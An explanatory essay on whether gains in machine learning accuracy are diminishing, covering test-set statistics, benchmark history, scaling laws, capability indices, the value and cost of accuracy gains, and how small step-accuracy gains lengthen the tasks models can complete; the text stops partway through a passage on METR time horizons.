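# Diminishing returns in machine learning accuracy and the turn from benchmarks to robustness in use

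## What test accuracy measures

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that reads handwritten digits, a developer collects thousands of images labeled with the correct digit, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match most of the labels. Since the late 1980s, researchers have judged such programs mainly by test accuracy, the share of correct answers they give on a set of examples not used in training.

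Many people in the field now argue that test accuracy deserves less attention. They say that gains in accuracy are shrinking and that the standard tests no longer distinguish between good systems, so researchers and companies should put more of their effort into how systems perform in use. Judging that argument requires knowing what an accuracy score measures and when it can be used to predict performance on new data.

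### Training set and test set

A program can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, and such a score does not show how it will handle a new image. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which the algorithm learns from, and a test set, which they withhold until training is over. They then count the algorithm's correct answers on the test set.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be the first use of a train-test split to a set of punch cards. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and recorded 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people. Highleyman mailed a copy of the data to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, where it got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow used the same split and reduced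 the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7% on Highleyman's characters, compared with an average of 15.7% for human readers.

What everyone wants from such a number is a forecast. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, separate the average error on the test items from the expected error, which is the average over an endless supply of new items from the same source. For accuracy, where each answer is simply right or wrong, the two quantities are:

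- test accuracy = (number of test items with f(x) = y) / n
- expected accuracy = the probability that f(x) = y for a new item (x, y) from P

Here f is the system, x an input, y the correct answer, n the number of test items and P the distribution the items come from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a researcher treat test accuracy as an estimate of expected accuracy. The test items must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them. Each item must be a separate random draw from P, and there must be enough items.

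Test accuracy estimates how accurate a system is on data from the same source as the test set. If users send the system data from a different source Q, the test score is still a good estimate of accuracy on the original source, but users care about accuracy on Q. This difference between the data used for training or testing and the data the system receives in use is called a distribution shift. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution.

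MNIST is a famous collection of handwritten digits. According to Hardt and Recht, its original training digits came from about 2,000 employees of the American Census Bureau and its original test digits from 500 high-school students. The makers of MNIST pooled the two groups and reshuffled them before splitting again. After that, a test score was a fair estimate of accuracy on new digits from the same mixture of people. It no longer measured how well a system trained on census employees' digits would read teenagers' digits, which is closer to what a post office or a bank would have wanted to know.

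Researchers openly break the independence condition. A standard statistics textbook tells them to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out once, at the end, but Hardt and Recht note that popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations. If developers fixed k systems in advance and tested them all on the same n items, the worst error among the k estimates would grow only in proportion to √(log k / n), so one test set could be used for a great many systems. But developers look at the result, change the system and test it again, which the guarantee does not cover. In their 1973 textbook, Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this "training on the testing data".

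### The sampling error of a score

Even a clean test set is finite, and another set of questions from the same source would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, which allows the use of ordinary survey statistics. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of questions, the standard error of the score is

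SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE.

If a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0095, or 0.95 of a percentage point, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 1.9 points. The interval is therefore 88.1% to 91.9%. Because n is under the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

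If two systems each score around 90% on separate samples of 1,000 questions, their scores must differ by about 2.6 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Systems tend to fail on the same hard questions, and this comparison cancels out the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the required difference falls to about 1.9 points.

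The simple formula can also understate the standard error. Many tests include several questions about the same passage of text, and a system that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them, so the test provides less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on it was 1.34 after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 by the simple formula.

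The usual confidence interval for accuracy, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is less reliable on short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A system that answers all of 20 questions correctly gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable with few questions, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 90 correct answers out of 100, the CLT interval is 84.1% to 95.9% and the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. This matters in practice because the harder and more specialised tests of recent years often have only tens or hundreds of questions.

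All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling test examples at random from P. The 1.9 points in the example do not account for data from a different source, so a system with a very narrow interval on its test can still do far worse on its users' data.

### Why benchmarks drove progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka list its usual parts as a learning problem, a dataset already split into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public leaderboard.

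DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence but had trouble telling whether it had got anything for its money. Benchmark testing grew out of this problem. In the mid-1980s, the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne had a government standards institute prepare shared speech recordings, and he graded his programme by performance on them. Kenneth Church, a language researcher whom Hardt and Recht quote, called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

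The best-known success was on ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The large drop came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points and turned most of the field towards deep learning.

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks this success needs explaining. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. In an essay for the institute and in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he starts from the fact that the practice violated its own theory. Statisticians prescribed keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put the test sets on the internet.

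Accuracy scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but model rankings largely do. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, mostly agrees with their order on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order agrees with the order on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it in as many other ways as they could manage. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Letting people train models however they liked and then ranking them on a common test therefore kept selecting designs that were also better on other datasets, even though their accuracy percentages were unreliable.

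Stable rankings seem to explain progress in research well, since somebody choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. They are less useful to a hospital deciding whether to let a system read its scans, which needs to know how often the system will be wrong there. The evidence for stable rankings also comes mostly from image classifiers trained on the same data. Hardt says the field got away with its methods "mostly by sheer luck", and he does not expect the same stability in language models. Benchmarks for those models combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top ones.

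### What counts as in-distribution for a model trained on the web

ImageNet came with a training set that anyone could download, so "the same source as the training data" had a definite meaning, but large language models learn from enormous collections of web text that their developers rarely disclose. Hardt compares testing these models to an exam for which some students have crammed, because a worse model may rank higher if it saw more material like the test. The extreme case is contamination, where the training data included the test items or close variants of them. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which evens out their preparation but does not reveal what the original training covered.

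A foundation model also has no single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training has several stages, each with its own data, and proposes a definition by stage. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data, for example if its probability is below some threshold. It is out-of-distribution for the model if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. A question in Welsh about tenancy law might be similar to some of the web text used in training but unlike anything in the smaller set of example answers from which the model later learned how to reply.

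The definition is clear enough, but applying it requires knowing how probable an input is under data that outsiders usually cannot inspect, as the paper acknowledges for commercial models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, likewise says that when the training mixture is opaque, it is hard to say which target distributions the model covers. It also treats the scoring rule as part of a language model's evaluation distribution. The same answers to the same questions can receive a different score under a stricter grader.

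For these models, calling a task "in-distribution" is usually a judgement about what the training data probably contained. A high score on a task that seems new may mean that the model generalises well, or that the task was less new than the testers thought.

### The argument in four premises

Researchers were complaining about the pursuit of accuracy before deep learning. David Aha built a widely used repository of datasets in the 1980s. Hardt and Recht quote his account of a 1995 conference where Lorenza Saitta attacked the dull papers that the repository had made possible. These papers made small changes to known algorithms and reported small but statistically significant gains.

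Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* makes the point more plainly, from the perspective of people who build products. It appeared in early 2021 in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. Ng says he has heard the same conversation too many times. An engineer reports that a system did well on the test set, a product manager replies that it doesn't work for the application, and the engineer can only repeat that it did well on the test set.

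Ng names three problems that average accuracy on a test set can miss. First, the world may change after release, or the users may differ from the people in the data. If a speech recogniser's training and test sets both include few British speakers, it can score well on average and then fail when the product becomes popular in Britain. Second, some items matter more than others. People forgive a search engine for a mediocre list of apple pie recipes, but somebody who types "youtube" wants one site. Third, a good average can hide a bad result for one group, such as applicants from an ethnic minority in a system that predicts who will repay a loan. Ng concludes that the engineer's job is to solve the problem at hand, using whatever tools are needed, including performance audits and human review. In a later letter, *Tips for Building Practical Machine learning systems*, he adds alert systems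 that flag changes in the data.

The wider argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Further gains in accuracy are getting smaller, or each gain costs more than the one before.
2. Benchmarks no longer separate the best systems, often because of saturation: the top scores lie so near the benchmark's ceiling that no statistical test can tell them apart.
3. Test accuracy does not settle how well a system performs in use.
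4. Robustness (how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change) and reliability (how consistent and predictable a system is, and how limited the harm when it fails) do not come with accuracy by themselves.

Conclusion: evaluation and development should shift effort from test accuracy to robustness and reliability.

People who make the argument often treat these claims as one, though one can hold some without the others. Ng's letter relies on the gap between performance on tests and in use, and on the idea that a more robust system would have narrowed it. He does not say that accuracy has stopped improving or that benchmarks no longer rank systems, and his complaint would stand even if accuracy were rising quickly every year. A crowded leaderboard does not establish that progress has slowed either, since the systems may have kept improving after the test no longer had questions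 hard enough to show it.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. If robustness did improve along with accuracy, a developer who wanted robust systems could just keep raising accuracy. And because the same money and time could go to either kind of work, shrinking gains in accuracy favour a shift only if work on robustness and reliability achieves more per unit of effort than the accuracy work it displaces.

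## Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that gains in accuracy are shrinking may mean that each further cut in error takes more data or computing power than the last, that systems improve less from one year to the next, or that a further gain is worth less to the system's users. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a company could pay ten times as much for its next improvement, get it on schedule and earn more from it than from all the earlier ones.

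All three meanings appear within a few paragraphs of *What Difference Does 99% Accuracy Make Over 95%?*, a column in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. The writer observes that each new record beats the last by less, that the improvement usually takes a lot of data, computing or labour, and that in most uses people could not tell a 95% system from a 99% one. The writer treats these as a single reason to stop chasing accuracy.

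### Returns per unit of data or compute

When researchers train the same kind of system with more and more data or computing power ("compute"), its error usually falls along a curve called a power law:

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of compute, a sets the height of the curve and b sets its steepness. The floor is the irreducible error, which no amount of compute removes. For example, some handwritten digits are so badly formed that nobody can tell whether the writer meant a 4 or a 9, and a system will get some of them wrong however long it trains. The remainder, a × C^(−b), is the reducible error.

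Reducible error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute, so a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/b) to halve it. That factor is about 10 when b is 0.3 and 2^20, or about a million, when b is 0.05.

Suppose a system has an error floor of 2% and a current error rate of 10%, leaving 8 reducible points. If b is 0.3, ten times the compute lowers the error to about 6%, a hundred times to 4% and a thousand times to 3%. The first tenfold increase gains 4 points and the third gains 1. These are diminishing returns in the economist's sense, but the curve has this shape from its first step, so it is no reason to expect progress to slow at any particular date.

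In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues measured how error fell as the training set grew and found power laws in every field they tried. The exponent b differed between applications, and theory did not predict it, so they had to measure it. Better model designs lowered the coefficient a but left b unchanged. They expected every curve to level off at its irreducible error given enough data.

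A developer also has to decide how large a model to train. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that the earlier work could not predict the error of a specified model, and offered a formula that predicts error from data and model size together. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which builds on it, adds that the power law approximates the error well only in certain regions. Adding data to a small model eventually stops helping, as does enlarging a model trained on very little data, so a plateau can mean that the developer has increased the wrong one of the two.

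For language models, researchers usually track loss instead of accuracy. A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the loss of language models to a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Their formula had no separate term for loss that cannot be removed, so the factor of a million applies to halving the whole loss, including any such part.

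Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor in their 2022 fit, which gave exponents of 0.34 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and 0.28 for the amount of data. If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the exponents combine into 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but far less than a million times. Anyone who cites an exponent as proof of a limit should also state the floor assumed in the fit.

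Steeply diminishing returns to compute also make better designs more valuable. A design that lowers a by 10% is equivalent to using 1.4 times as much compute if b is 0.3, and about eight times as much if b is 0.05.

The supply of compute matters too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years and a millionfold increase about fifteen. Developers have kept moving along the curve because they have kept multiplying their compute, and the claim about diminishing returns per unit of compute does not cover how long they can continue.

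### The pause in pretraining

In late 2024, many observers thought developers had reached the limits of pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's model Orion improved on its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

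The same article gave a different explanation, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, for why Anthropic never released its largest model of that generation. The firm said the model performed well and that Anthropic used it to help train a smaller one. Larger models cost more to run, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus but $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore had little reason to sell the largest model if training could give the smaller one most of the same knowledge.

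A year later, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch's estimate. Its main explanation was that companies lacked the chips for a run a hundred times larger and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. On that view, growth in pretraining had paused and would resume once the data centres were ready.

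In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, providing some evidence on who was right. The loss, which he calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and over 45% for recent models.

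In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. He argues that most of OpenAI's progress in the flat years came from training after the pretraining stage and from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the graph is right, the sceptics of 2024 mistook a real but temporary slowdown for the end of improvement.

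But the graph could be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, it would have hidden some of the progress in the flat years. The test data are also narrow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes them as a fixed snapshot of company code. Still, a second developer also got well below GPT-4's level, as Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokens.

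Nobody knows the floor for this dataset either. If it were 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of GPT-4's reducible loss; if it were 0.7, the fall would have removed 71%. In the caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects progress in loss to appear slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. The claim about ability is a conjecture. Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low loss does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

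Returns per unit of compute do diminish, then, and they did so throughout the years of fastest progress.

### Returns over time

A score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten as systems approach that maximum. A system that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy gains one point but makes half as many errors. Whether this counts as a small improvement depends on whether it is measured in points or in the share of errors removed.

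Besides points and error rates, statisticians use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper limit. The hypothetical system below halves its error rate every year.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% | 1.39 | – |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
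| 3 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.66 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 4.37 | 0.71 |

Progress has fallen to an eighth of its earlier rate in percentage points, but it is almost steady in log-odds, and the proportion of errors removed has not changed. The JPT writer's observation that each record beats the last by less would be true of this system every year, but it would not show whether the developers were running out of improvements.

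Log-odds can mislead in the opposite direction. On a test of 1,000 questions, moving from 998 correct answers to 999 adds about 0.69, nearly as much as the gain over the last year in the table, and the extra correct answer may be luck. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Using 99.9% gives 6.9, while 99.99% gives 9.2. Some tests also have errors in their answer keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

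A better way to see whether progress is slowing is to bring in harder tests as the old ones fill up and put all the results on one scale. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2025 for this purpose. It uses at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. In its original form the index assumes that

log-odds of a score = slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

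and the fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high capability even if the easy ones no longer distinguish it from its rivals. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

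Growth in the best score on this index has not slowed. Epoch AI found that the score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warned that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data into the late summer of 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. That slower rate is consistent with the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss figures, and it suggests that someone who looked only at these models would have had some reason to expect modest progress.

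New record-holders now beat their predecessors by smaller margins, which may be why progress can feel slower than it is. GPT-4 held the top place for about a year. Since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, scores rise by less than 2 points in seven weeks, which is too little to measure reliably. Epoch gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June, with 90% intervals several points wide that overlap almost completely. The gain over eighteen months is much clearer, at about 20 points from the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1, the leader in December 2024.

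In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and said it was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending the trend from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year would have given about 168. Part of the difference could come from a change of method, since Epoch had moved the index to a Bayesian model a week earlier (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised the problem of how to treat perfect scores. One score above the trend is weak evidence of further acceleration, but it is much harder to reconcile with a slowdown.

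How progress looks depends on the choice of scale. For another measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, Epoch AI takes logarithms so that regular doubling appears as a straight line. In raw hours, the same data would curve sharply upward. A steady rise in an index of benchmark scores could also coincide with slower gains in some kind of work the benchmarks leave out. But the ECI does not support the claim that AI systems are improving less each year than they used to. The usual evidence for that claim is that gains in percentage points shrink near 100%, which would happen whether the claim was true or false.

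### Returns in value

The JPT writer's third observation, that users rarely notice the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy, is about the value of accuracy. It seems doubtful, because someone who reads 20 outputs a day would see an average of one error a day from the 95% system and one every five days from the 99% system. But how much errors matter depends more on what people do about them than on whether they notice them.

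Suppose an accounts department uses a system to read 10,000 invoices a month. Checking an invoice costs $1, correcting an error found in a check costs $5, and an undetected error costs $200. Assume that the checks catch every error.

| Accuracy | Errors | Monthly cost if staff check every invoice | Monthly cost if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | $12,500 | $100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | $10,500 | $20,000 |
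| 99.9% | 10 | $10,050 | $2,000 |

The department checks everything at both 95% and 99% accuracy. It pays $10,000 for checking either way, so the four-point improvement saves it $2,000. At 99.9% it can stop checking, which cuts the bill from $10,500 to $2,000, a saving of $8,500 from less than one further point of accuracy.

Checking stops being worthwhile when the expected harm from an unchecked invoice falls below the cost of checking and correcting it. If e is the error rate, that means 200e < 1 + 5e, so e must be below 1/195, or about 0.5%. Returns do shrink beyond this threshold, since a system with 99.99% accuracy would save at most another $1,800. If a missed error cost $20,000, the threshold would rise to about 99.995% accuracy, and neither 99% nor 99.9% accuracy would justify stopping the checks. The value of an accuracy gain therefore depends on where it falls relative to a threshold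 that varies by job. The threshold also changes when a job needs many correct steps in a row, because errors compound.

The department also has to know that it has crossed the threshold. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, it would need to test the system on nearly 600 invoices from its own suppliers and find no errors. If it found one, it would need a larger test.

A general score can rise without any model reaching a threshold of this kind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which the organisation tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. The gains on the index have not yet helped an employer who wants to hand such work over completely, although they may have saved time for staff who check and finish what the models produce. The next gain could still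 be valuable, because it may be the one that brings a model up to the standard.

So there is no general law of diminishing value. The JPT article's claim holds for jobs where people will check every output anyway or where an error does almost no harm, but not for jobs where a small gain would let somebody stop checking.

### The price of the best performance

The calculation should also include what users pay for a gain. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled a large dataset of what benchmarks have cost to run. They argue that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only because developers used more costly models, so the scores may misrepresent what a dollar buys.

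The extra cost is easy to see in models that developers now sell with an adjustable effort setting, which controls how much a model writes before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests commercial models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at its highest setting and $2.72 at the next one down. At the highest setting, it cost 20% more per task than the previous version, even after a price cut, because it produced about 1.7 times as many tokens.

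Prices for a fixed level of performance, by contrast, have fallen. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a newer Epoch report, which concludes that such prices are falling faster for AI than they did for any other transformative technology in history. Eight days after its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched that model's score at about 40% of the cost per task. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI, which sells both models, claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost.

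These findings are compatible because gaining the last few points to reach the best available result takes a lot of resources at first, but achieving the same result later takes far fewer.

Ord's case for a slowdown concerns this price. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Ord argues that it improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer, and that answers of a fixed length improve much less. Longer thinking adds to the cost of every use, whereas developers pay for training only once. He also thought that growth in pretraining compute had stalled. If both points hold, further progress has to come mostly from spending more on each answer, and it will be slower than extrapolating past trends would suggest.

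Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that reasoning gets cheaper over time. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) summarizes his reply, which uses results from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, where one model could match another's score with far less written reasoning. If costs fall at the rate in the article's title, a task that costs $3.76 today would cost between 38 and 75 cents in a year.

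Denain's reply seems strong against the idea that a given ability will remain too expensive to use. It is weaker against Ord's point about the frontier, where the newest models have often reached their highest scores by using more tokens. Ord's premise about pretraining now looks weaker if OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are sound, though Ord is among those who doubt them. His argument is also a forecast, so the ECI's rise to date cannot refute it.

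Of the three claims, only the one about compute holds in general. It is enough to support part of the first premise, that each gain costs more than the one before. But a developer may still have reason to keep paying, because a more expensive gain can be worth more than it costs. An accounts department at 99% accuracy would have good reason to pay for the next half a point.

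## Small accuracy gains on long tasks

Many of the jobs that companies want AI to do take dozens or hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that tests made up of short questions give the illusion that progress is slowing, because a gain that looks negligible on one step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

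### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task it can complete at a chosen success rate s is the n for which p^n = s. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so this length, the horizon H, is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
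|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model's 50% horizon is the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without an error. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a short test, but it makes this horizon about ten times as long. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For example, raising step accuracy from about 98.9% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 64 steps to 128.

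Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic and similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". For any p below 1, p^n approaches zero as the task gets longer. Both the pessimistic and optimistic readings are correct, and they differ only in that the first holds p fixed and lengthens the task, while the second holds the success rate fixed and improves p.

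Compute still has diminishing returns under this formula. If step error falls as C^(−b), where C is compute, the horizon grows as C^b, so with b at 0.3 a developer needs ten times the compute to double the horizon. An error floor would matter even more, because a model that could never get below a 2% error rate per step would be limited to a 50% horizon of about 34 steps.

### Errors that breed errors

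The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that it never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues present both assumptions as simplifications, and their experiment contradicts the first for many models.

The researchers wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it, so they gave the models both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new total. The researchers told the models to answer without writing out any working.

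Five of the seven models tested this way got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although most of them would have scored about the same on a single-turn test. This is the paper's best evidence for the illusion of diminishing returns, since it does not depend on the formula.

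Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing context, which is all the text the model is given, or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy dropped in both large and small models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake.

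They looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. By their estimate, something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are rough because whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

Reasoning models did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation, or that the models may have ignored the old answers, which their written reasoning never mentioned. Hiding most of the history also helped models without reasoning, but this only works when a task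 does not depend on what happened long before.

The second assumption, that models never repair mistakes, is harder to judge from this experiment because its scoring counts any error as a failure. When asked to recheck their totals at each turn, some models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made new arithmetic errors while checking. A coding assistant can recover from mistakes more easily because it can run the program, see that it fails and try again. Where mistakes are easy to detect and undo, the formula will understate how long a task the model can finish.

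In a final test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. With written working, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, these results would imply a step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

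These models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The task is also artificial, since a spreadsheet could do the sums. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

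METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, or falls back on estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent, meaning a model equipped with tools so that it can act over many steps, then attempts each task, normally six times. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, METR fits a separate curve for each model:

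ln( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's general ability and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is 0 when P is 50% and about 1.39 when P is 80%, so

- 50% horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes
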